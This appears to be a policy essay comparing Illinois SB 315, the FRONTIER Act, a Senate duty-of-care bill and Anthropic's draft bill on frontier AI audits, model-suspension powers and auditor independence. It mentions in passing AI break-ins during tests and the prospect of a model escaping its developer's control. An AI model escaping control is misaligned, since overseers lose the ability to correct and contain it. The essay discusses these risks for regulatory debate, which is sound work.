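Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

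According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), these developers must also publish a safety framework that covers risks from models a company uses only internally, report on new models before deploying them, and report critical safety incidents. Covering internal models matters because several of the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois strengthened the channels employees can use to report dangers inside a company.

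Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties reach $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported. For a company that takes in $10 billion a year, the maximum penalty is 0.03 percent of annual revenue. The law gives the state no power to block a model. Lawmakers also postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which delays the first audits.

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, which makes the developer's promises more reliable. But the audit doesn't make those promises more demanding. If the developer in the hospital example had never promised to run the missing test, it could have passed the audit without running it.

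### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would fill that gap for the largest companies. A developer would need an annual compliance audit like Illinois's if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

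A verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding. Within another week, the verifier would tell the developer whether it considered the response adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in its own report to the department. In the hospital example, a verifier could recommend the missing test even if the company's framework didn't mention it.

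King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, likes this design because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards that soon went out of date. But the Act's own standard is loose. It accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and $60 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if a $1 billion safeguard could halve the harm. Negligence law would require that safeguard. The Act also sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendations, though the department's regulations might add one.

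The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek up to $1 million for each day a developer broke the audit or reporting rules, or up to $365 million for a violation lasting a year.

The Act's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

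If a verifier concludes that a model on sale could give an amateur working instructions for a pathogen, the verifier must notify the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the developer to withdraw the model. The secretary normally has to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step in an emergency. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can request a hearing at the department within the first ten days. To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary must make written findings and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. The penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeys could go to prison for ten years.

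No court could review the first order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales without a judge considering whether the danger was real. In return, no federal official, including the president, could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would also have to notify Congress of every order within three days and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

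Six representatives, three from each party, sponsored the bill. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, have been negotiating a different bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty could apply to a danger the company had never mentioned, unlike an audit of the company's own framework.

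The government could also block models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so the penalties were unknown.

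Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the talks at that time considered this the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and thought the senators might introduce it within days. By the end of November, Stanton was describing federal AI legislation as largely stalled.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

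The draft would cover some models that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. The draft's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual figure, combined with $500 million in revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

However, its power to stop a model is weaker. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, the department would then have to persuade a federal court to stop the model. The required scale of harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the model would stay on sale until a judge agreed.

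| | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the outside reviewers | No licensing agency | Commerce Department licenses verifiers | Evaluators certify themselves and register |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody under this law | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
| How long the first order lasts | No such order | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
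| Status in early December 2026 | Signed; takes effect in 2028 | In House committees | Not introduced |

None of the three would give developers immunity from ordinary negligence suits, so the families in the hospital example could still sue.

### Whether the draft would protect dangerous models

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft at once. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be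 the reason for the case, but the wording favors the developer.

Hashim also reports that the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That might defeat the part of Florida's court request that concerns OpenAI's new models. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

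Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He compared the requirement to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers, but conceded that the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when needed. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

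Which of them is right depends largely on how often the models the government blocks would be dangerous. Suppose that wrongly blocking a model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $2 billion. Suppose also that leaving a dangerous model on sale during two weeks of litigation carries a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, or $5 billion in expected harm. Blocking first is then better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 29 percent. A secretary may well be right that often when acting on a good verifier's report, but not when acting out of spite. Larger potential disasters lower the threshold, which favors Mowshowitz. A reasonable compromise would let the secretary block a model immediately but require a judge to review the order within a few days.

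Cimino and the draft's critics also disagree about how the draft would affect the government's existing powers. Stanciuc writes that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says it doesn't replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. If Cimino is right, officials could still improvise as they did with Fable 5, and the draft would give Anthropic less protection from abuse than the FRONTIER Act would.

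He promised to revise the sections on state law to make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, but he didn't offer to drop the court requirement.

### Amodei's account of the draft

In early December, Amodei replied to Charlie Bullock, who had written that Anthropic must now be judged by its actions. Amodei wrote that the text was an attempt to put Anthropic's policy framework into legislative language because some congressional offices had asked for it, and was not a first draft of a full bill. He admitted that the company shouldn't have packaged it like one and that the text's preemption clause was too broad, and he took responsibility for both mistakes. He also said he had never read the text, because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law, according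 to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026).

That is somewhat hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in October, when a spokesperson described the draft's contents to Politico as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A company can support ideas without supporting every clause, but congressional staff would reasonably have taken the text as a guide to what Anthropic would accept.

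Amodei presented the draft as a small part of a long effort for stronger rules. He said he had sketched alternative designs for California's SB 1047 and called the governor about it, and that Anthropic had since sought laws stronger than California's SB 53 in five other states, including Florida and Utah. Some readers asked why the head of an AI company should be designing the laws that govern it. Legislators do need technical help, and lobbyists in every industry suggest wording, but the draft illustrates the risk, because it was weakest where a strict rule would have burdened Anthropic most. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside the company.

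### Auditors who work for the companies they audit

SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all let developers choose who checks them. Fathom welcomes the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers, but competition could reward lenient verifiers. The same could happen among the private certifiers in Dean Ball's plan, and Bullock expects it to happen among the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft.

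A ban on tying payment to the results doesn't remove this pressure. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for another nine years. A harsh report doesn't reduce this year's fee, but it puts $90 million of future fees at risk. The problem is worse when there are few developers, since an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another.

Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors can sell to clients and creating a board to inspect auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, which suggests the arrangement can be tolerable if someone checks the auditors' work.

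The best evidence on how to make third-party audits more honest comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on particle pollution. The true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and retested some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

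The FRONTIER Act contains some of these safeguards. Developers and their annual auditors couldn't have a financial interest in each other, verifiers could lose their licenses, and the department could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But verifiers would have broad immunity if a disaster followed, and each developer would still choose its own verifier. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and have the department assign verifiers, while letting a developer reject one that also worked for a competitor.

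That would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but checking the verifiers' work would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where inspectors could measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the readings. Two honest experts can test the same model and disagree about whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen, so it would be hard to tell a lenient verifier from one who had made a reasonable mistake.
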